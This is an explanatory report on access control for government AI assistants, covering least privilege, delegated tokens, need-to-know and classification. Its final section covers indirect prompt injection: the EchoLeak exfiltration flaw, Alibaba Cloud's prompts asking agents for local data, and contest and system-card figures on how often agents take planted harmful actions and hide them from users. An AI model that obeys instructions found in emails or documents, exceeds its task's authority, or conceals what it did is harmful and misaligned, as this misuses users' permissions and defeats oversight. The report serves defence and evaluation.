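|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the officer's new mail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Answer a question about leave rules | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Draft an order for an exercise | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Check on fuel and request it if necessary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

Even the most demanding of these tasks uses only a fifth of the assistant's privileges. Adding a privilege makes the assistant more useful but also makes its old tasks riskier, because every task that doesn't need the privilege now runs with one more excess privilege. If the headquarters lets the assistant book aircraft, the assistant can also book aircraft while it is summarising mail.

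A plain count treats all privileges as equal, but some carry more authority than others. Suppose each supply privilege scores 50, because it can move real goods, and every other privilege scores 1. The excess on the mail summary is then 215, of which the supply privileges account for 200. Switching off the supply tool while the assistant summarises mail removes only four of the nineteen excess privileges but 93% of the weighted excess. The weights are arbitrary, but the result will be similar wherever a few privileges carry most of the authority. A crude division can therefore remove much of the excess authority even if nobody can work out *N(t)* exactly. It is especially worthwhile for mail, because strangers can send text to the assistant that way.

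### Can a general-purpose assistant comply?

There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. Least privilege limits a program to *N(t)* while it works on task *t*.
2. A general-purpose assistant has to handle any task in a wide set *T*, and those tasks need different privileges.
3. Somebody has to fix the assistant's privileges before knowing which task comes next.
4. The assistant must therefore hold the union *U*, or some of its tasks will fail.
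5. So it holds more than *N(t)* on almost every task and violates least privilege.

Premise 1 can be disputed by reading "the job" broadly, but least privilege would then not limit much damage. AC-6 refers to assigned tasks in the plural, and if the assigned job is to help the officer with whatever comes up, then all 20 privileges are necessary and the assistant complies. The old OpenSSH server, whose design Provos and colleagues set out to fix, would also comply on that reading, because it needed the superuser's power at some point in each connection.

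Premise 2 describes the products as companies sell them, but it fits some installations less well. The news-briefing agent that Silas Schaeffer built on GenAI.mil, for example, had one task and could not reach a mailbox. An office could set up a dozen narrow agents like that instead of one broad assistant, though staff would have to pick the right one and carry results between them. This would reduce excess privilege but give up some generality.

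Premise 3 is the weakest. OpenSSH's monitor already changes which requests it accepts as a login proceeds, so a program's privileges need not stay fixed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further for agents, advising operators to limit access to the exact resources, operations and period needed, set privileges for each sub-task, and revoke elevated rights as soon as the sub-task ends. Temporary credentials that expire with the job would replace permanent passwords and keys.

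For the fuel task, the software could grant permission to read one mailbox, search one collection and submit one fuel request below a set quantity, all within ten minutes. This would reduce the excess from 17 to zero. The argument is therefore wrong about what is possible, but it still describes what happens when an administrator connects all four tools and leaves them connected.

Short-lived grants change authorization while a system is running, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "a severe complication". They illustrated it with the question of whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a certain file. To answer it, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, if an assistant can obtain any of the 20 privileges by asking for them, its real excess privilege is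 close to what it was before, however short each grant is.

Another problem is that nobody may know *N(t)* at the start. The officer wants fuel requested only if it hasn't come through, and the assistant has to read the mail to find out. If the software issues the supply privilege at the outset, the assistant may hold it unnecessarily. If the software waits, the model will have read text from outside by the time it requests the privilege. The officer's request mentions fuel, so a fairly good solution here is for the software to set aside a fuel-only grant before the model opens any mail. That does not work for "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the mail determines the task.

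Revoking a privilege to read is less effective than revoking a privilege to act. Once a grant to submit supply requests expires, the assistant can't submit another. But when a grant to search expires, the passages the assistant has already retrieved stay in the model's context until the application starts a new one.

The agencies recommend these measures but report no trials of them, so their guidance does not show how much excess privilege the measures remove in practice. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests they do not consider temporary credentials sufficient for riskier or more sensitive work.

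### Who decides what the task needs

If privileges depend on the task, someone or something must decide what each task requires. The model is often best placed to predict the next step, but letting it approve its own requests would bring back the problem with O'Hara. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want agents barred from changing their own privileges, and want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs a person's approval.

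The officer knows what the request was for but may not know which of twelve collections holds the exercise plan, and probably doesn't want to choose privileges from a list thirty times a day. According to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, people make errors if they have to translate their aims into a "radically different specification language".

Administrators can write rules in advance, so that a fuel request always receives the same three privileges. This should work well for routine tasks, which may be most tasks. But something still has to match the officer's request to a rule, and if another language model does this, a model again influences which privileges are granted. This is safer if that model sees only the officer's request and none of the mail. Some designs for keeping authority outside the model develop this idea further.

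No rule will fit unusual tasks. Saltzer and Schroeder advised refusing access by default, because people soon notice a wrong refusal, while wrongly granted access can go unnoticed in normal use. That is sound for security, but it also means administrators will get complaints about grants that are too small and hardly any about grants that are too large. Unless somebody looks for unused privileges, the grants will tend to grow until they are again close to the combined privileges of all tasks.

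## Whose permissions an assistant acts with

When the headquarters assistant opens a document or files a supply request, the receiving system checks an account before allowing the action. That account could be the assistant's own or the officer's, or the assistant could use a temporary permission issued for the task. The choice affects what the assistant can reach and whom an investigator will later find in the records. It also determines whether people can use the assistant to get things they couldn't get themselves.

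### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. A customer could name a file in which the compiler would save debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and saved them in a file in its home directory. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

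One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer's own account could not write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that saved the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the engineers later gave the compiler the extra permission.

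The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them. Some applications soon needed more than two sources, and at one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

An assistant with broad access can also become a confused deputy, as the procurement agent does in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The agencies add that the agent's audit logs would look legitimate, which would delay detection.

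### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference to a particular resource that also carries the right to use it. In Tymshare's system, the customer supplied a file name, and the operating system separately checked whether the compiler could write to that file. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on, and typing the file's name would not give the compiler access to it.

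Hardy reported that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, and performed very well. Hardy worked for the company that developed KeyKOS, one of these systems, so this is partly a developer's view of its own product. Hardy also warned that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms had the disadvantages of both. This is a concern for governments because their existing file stores mostly rely on names and access lists.

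For the headquarters assistant, a capability might work like an attachment. The officer attaches the exercise plan, and the software lets the model read that document and no other. If an email mentions a file in the commander's folder, the model has the file's name but no permission to open it.

Capabilities give less control over how a model chooses among the things it can already use. The compiler's code always sent statistics to one place and debugging output to another, so giving it the right references was enough. A model makes a new choice each time, so if it holds one capability to request fuel and another to request ammunition, text it reads may still affect which one it uses.

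### Three arrangements for the headquarters assistant

Suppose 50 officers share the assistant and, as in the earlier example, each officer's work needs 20 privileges. Two of these are private, for the officer's own mailbox and drafts folder, and the other 18 are the same for everyone. The table shows what the assistant can reach when one officer asks it to check on fuel and request some if necessary, a task that needs three privileges.

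| Arrangement | What it can reach | Who appears in the audit log | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service account | 118 privileges, including all fifty mailboxes | The assistant | One officer sees or changes another's material |
| The user's full permissions | The officer's 20, plus anything else the officer's account can do | The officer | Anything the officer could have done, under the officer's name |
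| A narrow delegated token | The three that the task needs | The officer and the assistant | A wrong action within the task, such as a bad fuel request |

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. To serve all fifty officers, the assistant's account needs the 18 privileges they share and two private ones for each officer, or 118 in total. Any one officer is entitled to only 20 of these, so a confused deputy could misuse the other 98. The mail server cannot enforce each officer's limits, because every request comes from the same account. The assistant's own software has to track which officer is asking and filter the results, and if the filter fails once, a captain may get a general's mail. The log will show that the assistant read the message, but an investigator who wants to know why needs a second log that matches each action to a user.

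A service account is still fine for some jobs. If the assistant only searches a policy library that everyone may read, no officer can use it to see documents that only another officer is allowed to read.

Running the assistant with the user's full permissions solves the captain's case, because the mail server applies the captain's own limits. It can also give the assistant privileges that nobody meant it to have. The drafting tool only saves orders in a folder, but if an officer's account can issue them, software logged in as that officer may be able to issue them too.

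NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on agents and identity, describes a common pattern in which people give agents their own passwords. Others run an agent on their own computer under their own account. Both practices are convenient, but they undermine non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular person took an action so that the person can't credibly deny it later. If the supply log shows that an officer ordered 90,000 litres of fuel instead of 9,000, the officer can blame the assistant, and the log won't show which of them made the mistake. The officer may also have to answer for an order that the assistant placed unprompted.

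Running the assistant with the user's permissions doesn't eliminate the confused deputy problem either. The officer can no longer use the assistant to exceed their own access, but someone who emails the officer might use it to gain the officer's access by hiding instructions in the text.

A delegated token avoids most of this. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to get access. If *P* is the set of things the officer may do and *G* is the set granted for the task, the token allows only *P* ∩ *G*, the things in both. The assistant therefore cannot exceed the officer's permissions, even if an administrator writes *G* too broadly, and it cannot use any of the officer's permissions that fall outside *G*.

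### How a token can name two parties

Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, a security blogger's article, points out that a suitable standard has existed since January 2020. OAuth is a widely used set of rules for giving one program limited access to another, and an extension called token exchange puts two identities in one token. With it, the fuel request might go like this:

1. The officer logs in, and an identity server gives the assistant's software a token that represents the officer.
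2. The software proves its own identity to an authorization server, for instance with a short-lived certificate.
3. It presents the officer's token and asks for a new one that is good only for submitting a fuel request to the supply system.
4. The server checks that the officer may make such requests and that the assistant may make them for the officer. It issues a token that names the officer as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
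5. The supply system checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions. It files the request and logs both names.

Ordinary tokens have two weaknesses here. First, many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets hold of them, and NIST notes that organisations often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a newer OAuth extension, makes a stolen token much less useful on its own by requiring the program to prove that it also holds a secret key. Second, permissions in traditional tokens are coarse. For example, permission to submit supply requests covers both a jerrycan of fuel and a tanker load. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let a token carry details such as the item, quantity and delivery point.

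Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another. The token-exchange standard can record earlier actors in the chain, but that record is informational and should not affect the receiving system's decision to allow access. A proposed format called Transaction Tokens would carry the original authorization through the whole chain and is meant to reduce the permissions each time one program passes the task to the next.

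Even a perfect token records only who delegated the task and which program acted. Someone investigating a bad fuel request would also want to know which emails and documents the model read before filling in the form.

### NIST's work in 2026

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks for comments on a possible NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. It calls for systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated the task, and track the prompts and data behind its actions. It also asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

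The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. In the meantime, NIST advised in an August article that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system operating them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

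The demonstration is still a plan. NCCoE, the NIST centre that would run it, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" is the new official term for AI.) The centre intends to produce a guide to working examples built in its laboratories with commercial products. For now, an agency that wants to connect an assistant has to assemble the pieces itself.

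Most of the necessary components exist, so the delay matters less than it might seem, but few organisations have much experience using them for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are "still maturing". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists delegated authority and large-scale access control among the long-term problems raised by highly autonomous agents. A decades-old supply system may not accept tokens, in which case somebody has to build a gateway in front of it.

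Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation, or document lookup, from NIST's planned project. This gap matters for government assistants because much of the trouble with need-to-know arises in that kind of search, which GenAI.mil has offered since its launch.

### Need-to-know and old permission errors

Under the need-to-know rule, officers should see a secret document only if they have a secret clearance and their work requires it. File permissions are supposed to enforce this rule, but they only record what access someone once granted, not whether the officer's work requires it.

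Suppose a clerk shared a folder of disciplinary reports with the whole headquarters six years ago, meaning to share it with three people. Nobody noticed, because nobody else knew the folder existed or had reason to browse to it. Then the headquarters installs an assistant that searches everything each officer can open. An officer asks whether a certain sergeant is suitable for a posting, and the answer quotes a report from the folder. The assistant used only files the officer had permission to open, but the folder's permissions were wrong, and poor search had hidden the error until then.

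A delegated token doesn't fix this by itself. If the officer's permissions include the folder and the task is a general search, then *P* ∩ *G* includes the folder too. The headquarters could limit searches to collections that someone has reviewed, but they would then miss useful documents. Alternatively, it could clean up the permissions before turning the assistant on. That would have been worth doing anyway, but it becomes much more urgent when the assistant can search every folder to answer a single question.

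Sensitivity labels offer a second check. An organisation can label an email confidential and set a policy that stops an assistant from processing it, even when the user is allowed to read it. In early 2026 this check failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose chat feature summarised labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite policies to exclude them. The fault came to light among civilian customers.

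Microsoft blamed a code error and deployed a fix. It acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the messages, but said that its access controls had remained intact and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since people can normally read their own sent mail and drafts. But these customers had also tried to control which software processed the mail, and that control failed. A summary is also easier than the original to paste somewhere without its label. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must check every access applies here, because two unchecked folders were enough to defeat the policy.

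### Classification by compilation

Checking access to each document separately can fail to protect secrets even when every permission and label is correct. A headquarters might hold three unclassified records. One shows that a battalion has cancelled leave for the first half of May, another is an order for cold-weather clothing in that battalion's sizes, and the third is a booking for port services. Each record is routine, but someone who reads all three may be able to work out when and roughly where the battalion is going, which could well be secret.

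US Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the standard for classification, and the separate items must not reveal it.

People could always combine records, but they needed time and some idea of what to look for. An assistant may do it while answering an innocent question such as "what is the battalion doing in May?" The answer might have no classification marking, because none of its sources had one. If the assistant runs on an unclassified network, that network may now hold classified information it is not approved to hold, although nobody decided to put it there.

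The number of combinations makes this hard to prevent in advance. An official can review 1,000 documents one at a time, but the same documents form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, and the labels on individual documents don't show which ones are not.

An organisation can keep certain collections apart, so that no single search covers both leave records and port bookings. It can also have someone check answers on sensitive subjects before they leave the system. Separation blocks some legitimate staff work, because planning a deployment requires combining such records. The checker, meanwhile, has to recognise a secret that appears in none of the source documents. In February, Booth and colleagues listed as open questions how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether a user may see the result.

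### The Army's memo on its command platform

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype command platform that the US Army tested in 2025, had a more basic problem with need-to-know. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with shared data, and the defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. NGC2 is not an AI assistant, but an assistant working with its user's permissions can be no more selective than the platform it runs on.

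Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorizing Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo on 5 September 2025 that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, 2025). "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Any authorized user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

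An assistant using the officer's full permissions on that prototype could have searched everything, and no log would have recorded what it read. A delegated token would have restricted the assistant only as much as the task grant did, because the officer's own permissions set no limit.

The Army said it had mitigated the risks, Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform.

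Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, gave a more specific explanation in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), saying the company had turned on features that its Lattice software already had but that were not part of the initial prototype. This would explain a quick repair, but it also suggests that the memo was right about the initial prototype, because access controls don't restrict anyone until they are turned on. Palantir's answer doesn't fully address the complaint, since a platform with no known flaws can still let every user see everything.

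Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to how Chiulli had raised the problem. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," Obadal said, arguing that the right people should have talked it over. A conversation may well be faster, but it leaves less of a record for the next official deciding whether to accept the system's risk.

The programme has since grown. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the platform's common data layer, with Palantir still a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In July, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the work is part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion and that the Army was preparing to send parts of the system to more units.

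By August the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. During one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's defences over the previous year.

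These measures address the memo's complaints about unvetted applications fairly directly. There is less public evidence about who can see which data. Vendors redesigned the login so that soldiers wearing gloves would not have to keep entering long passwords, and officials told Axios that layered controls still run in the background. The officials did not explain whether those controls now limit each soldier to the data justified by their clearance and duties.

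### Software that helps set the labels

Access rules depend on classification labels, and the Defense Department is now testing AI to set those labels. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment of automated security classification within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The deployment will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed.

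If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. These decisions first establish that a kind of information is classified at a certain level, such as secret. Designated officials have historically made them, and other staff apply them when marking documents.

According to an August notice to industry, hundreds of officials make classification decisions with dated software, which results in outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with information that people mislabel or protect too much or too little. Over-classification can keep information from allies who need it.

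Wallin also warned that AI could produce misclassifications faster. A 1% error rate across the backlog would mean 1.4 million wrongly handled pages. That might still be an improvement on the current rate, which is high according to the notice, so the pilot needs to measure both rates. It should also count labels that are too high separately from labels that are too low. Someone frustrated by too high a label may complain, but too low a label lets more people open the document without anyone changing the permissions.

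A mistake in a department's only reference for labeling information can spread further than one official's misjudgment, which affects the documents that rely on that official's guidance. Every system that uses the reference may apply the wrong label, including assistants that rely on labels to decide what to leave out of an answer. Correcting the entry would fix future searches but wouldn't recall a document already sent to a partner.

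Compilation is also a problem for the pilot. Wallin said that faster declassification could make it easier for an adversary to work out something sensitive from separately released pieces. A tool that judges each document correctly could still add to this risk unless it also accounts for what the department has already released.

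## Prompt injection through the tools an assistant uses

Correct permissions and labels control which files an assistant can open, but not how the model responds to the text inside them. A sentence in a stranger's email can still lead the headquarters assistant to use the officer's permissions to request fuel for another unit.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts a hostile instruction in something the assistant will later read, whereas in the direct form the user types the instruction. Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the indirect form in 2023. It is probably the bigger worry on a government network, because the users have usually passed a background check and the people writing to them often haven't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

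### Instructions and data in one stream

Engineers new to prompt injection tend to compare it with SQL injection, a much older problem with databases. Programs use the SQL language to query a database. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. Attackers have read and altered whole databases this way.

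Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for a value, such as a surname, and sends the value separately. The database then treats the value as data, whatever it contains.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research, who calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it. It receives both instructions and emails as tokens and processes them in the same way. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, the model has no separate channel that would mark the sentence as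 data.

David C accepts that labels, training and detectors can make attacks harder, but thinks they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't separate the two. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can always reword the attack. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could have fixed Tymshare's compiler, but David C thinks no such fix is available for a model, so designers should try to reduce how often attacks succeed and how much damage each one can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

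SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built SQL into much of the web without protecting it. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if organisations deploy assistants everywhere before they address prompt injection.

The argument against guarantees is strong, because without an enforced boundary nobody can promise that a model will never obey instructions in an email. It doesn't establish how often models obey them, which only testing can settle. The argument also applies only to the model. The ordinary software that runs the tools can still keep commands and data apart, and several designs rely on this to keep authority outside the model.

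### The tool boundary

A tool boundary is the point where text or requests pass between the model's context and another system. In the headquarters assistant's fuel task, text enters through this boundary twice, from the mailbox and the exercise plan, before the fuel request goes out.

An injection can generally do serious harm only if the assistant reads text that an outsider could have written, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. The software developer Willison (2025) calls the data-theft version of this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker needs the outside text to inject instructions and the access to have something to steal. If the assistant can't act or send data out, the worst result is a misleading answer, which can still be bad if an officer acts on it.

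| Tool | Text from outsiders | Something valuable | A way to act or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Yes, from anyone who can write to the officer | The officer's correspondence | No |
| Search | Some, if outsiders wrote any of the documents | The document store | No |
| Drafting | No | Earlier drafts, perhaps | Weak, since a person must issue the order |
| Supply | Little | Stock and money | Yes |

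None of the four tools is very alarming alone. The mail tool only reads, and the supply tool sees hardly any text from strangers. The risk comes from connecting both to the same model, so an official who approves tools one at a time could approve all four without considering the combination. The third column is also easy to get wrong, because anything that makes the surrounding software contact an outside computer is a way to send data out, even if nobody listed it as a tool.

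### EchoLeak and a case from 2026

All three conditions were present in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security research team Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. A single email could make Copilot disclose data from its context to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot could draw on emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The attack used Copilot's permission to read what its user could read.

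The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The fix was in place by June, about two months before Microsoft offered Copilot in the Defense Department's level 5 cloud.

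Reddy and Gujral found in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's existing classifier for catching injected prompts. Permission checks did not help either, because Copilot was allowed to read the data. Copilot lacked a control on where the data could go afterwards.

In the second case, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of Alibaba Cloud's measures against abuse, and the company said it would stop sending them. Such a prompt can use only the permissions the agent already has, so an agent that could not read anything on its user's computer could not disclose local data.

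Researchers found EchoLeak, and it had no known victims, whereas Alibaba Cloud's prompts were in real use. Microsoft fixed its product, but Alibaba Cloud promised to change only its own behavior, so an agent that would have answered its prompts may still answer similar ones from another sender.

### What tests have measured

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public contest to find out how often such attacks work. Several AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute supported the contest, and staff of the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped write the paper on the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios.

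Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages, and let the contestant write one part of what the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. One such action was marking an email about a contract deadline as read. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against each of the 13 models. Attempts succeeded most often against agents using ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

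The headline rates count only attempts in which the model both took the harmful action and concealed it, so they understate how often models took the action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and revealed it in roughly half of those. Such a disclosure would help an officer, though it may come too late to stop the action.

Other features of the contest push the rates up. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks that build up over several turns.

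Contestants' 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An organisation that uses one company's model to check the work of another's therefore shouldn't assume that the two will fail independently.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a test of hard science questions and attack success rates was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although the two models scored about the same on the science questions. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.

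The newest detailed figures come from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and another for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Both include two kinds of test by Gray Swan. A fixed benchmark replays attacks that contestants found earlier. An adaptive test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains against older Claude models in 40 coding scenarios. Shade then gets 200 attempts at a newer model in each of the same scenarios.

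| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | With repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of 12,000 | 13 of 37 scenarios |
| Public contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of 19,600 | 37 of 37 scenarios |
| Fixed benchmark, July (1,130 attacks) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Fixed benchmark, July (1,130 attacks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
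| Fixed benchmark, September (1,804 attacks) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Adaptive coding test, July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% of 8,000 | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger adaptive coding test, September | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% of 8,000 | 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger adaptive coding test, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% of 8,000 | 38 of 40 scenarios |

In July, Opus 5 with thinking (the setting in which the model reasons before it answers) looked nearly immune. For the September card, Gray Swan used a version of Shade it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and nine in ten attempts succeeded. The old version still succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 in September, so most of the increase came from the better attacker.

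Even the fixed benchmark changed between the two cards. Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Part of the increase may come from a change in Anthropic's setup. In September, if a classifier judged that a request touched on hacking, the software passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, to answer.

This fallback accounts for Fable 5.1's poor result on the stronger coding test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Every success came through Opus 4.8, the older model, which must have failed to resist the attack nearly nine times in ten. The safeguard against misuse for hacking had sent most of the test to a model less resistant to prompt injection. A customer who picks a model for its resistance needs to know which model will answer.

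Anthropic also tested probes, which inspect the results that tools return before the model acts on them. The probes cut the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell only from 38 to 36. An attacker would therefore need more attempts but could still succeed in nearly as many scenarios. Nasr and colleagues (2025) had found a similar weakness in published defences. Attacks adapted to each defence got past many whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

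Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, was less successful when agents operated a screen instead of writing code. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts. Gray Swan may have worked hardest on attacks against coding agents, so the coding figures are an uncertain guide to the risk for an assistant that reads mail.

Fable 5.1 is also no longer the newest model in its line, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

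Governments and their suppliers also run such tests. The US Army's in-house tool, ARGUS, puts language models through more than 1,000 tests for prompt injection, bias and harmful content before deployment, according to *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (Hochenberg, 2026). It can also block malicious prompts and outputs once a model is in use. If the tests ARGUS runs are a fixed set, a good score would have the same weakness as July's 0.2% result. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the Defense Department's May agreements, lists Gray Swan's prompt injection test and a public bug bounty among the outside evaluations in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

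### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Against a model ten times as resistant, at 0.1% per attempt, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, and sending 1,000 emails costs very little.

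Real attempts aren't independent, so repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In an older Gray Swan test, an attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and over 99% within a hundred. July's adaptive coding test shows the same pattern. At 0.56% per attempt, 200 independent attempts should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 13.

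The formula overestimates here because an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones, and an attack that fails once on a hard target will often fail again. In the extreme case, a 1% rate could mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never works in the rest. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would then have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, the same as a single attempt.

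An attacker who sees how a model responds can improve the next attempt, so a success rate measured on early attempts may be far too low for later ones. In the contest, successes against several models climbed faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found attacks they could reuse.

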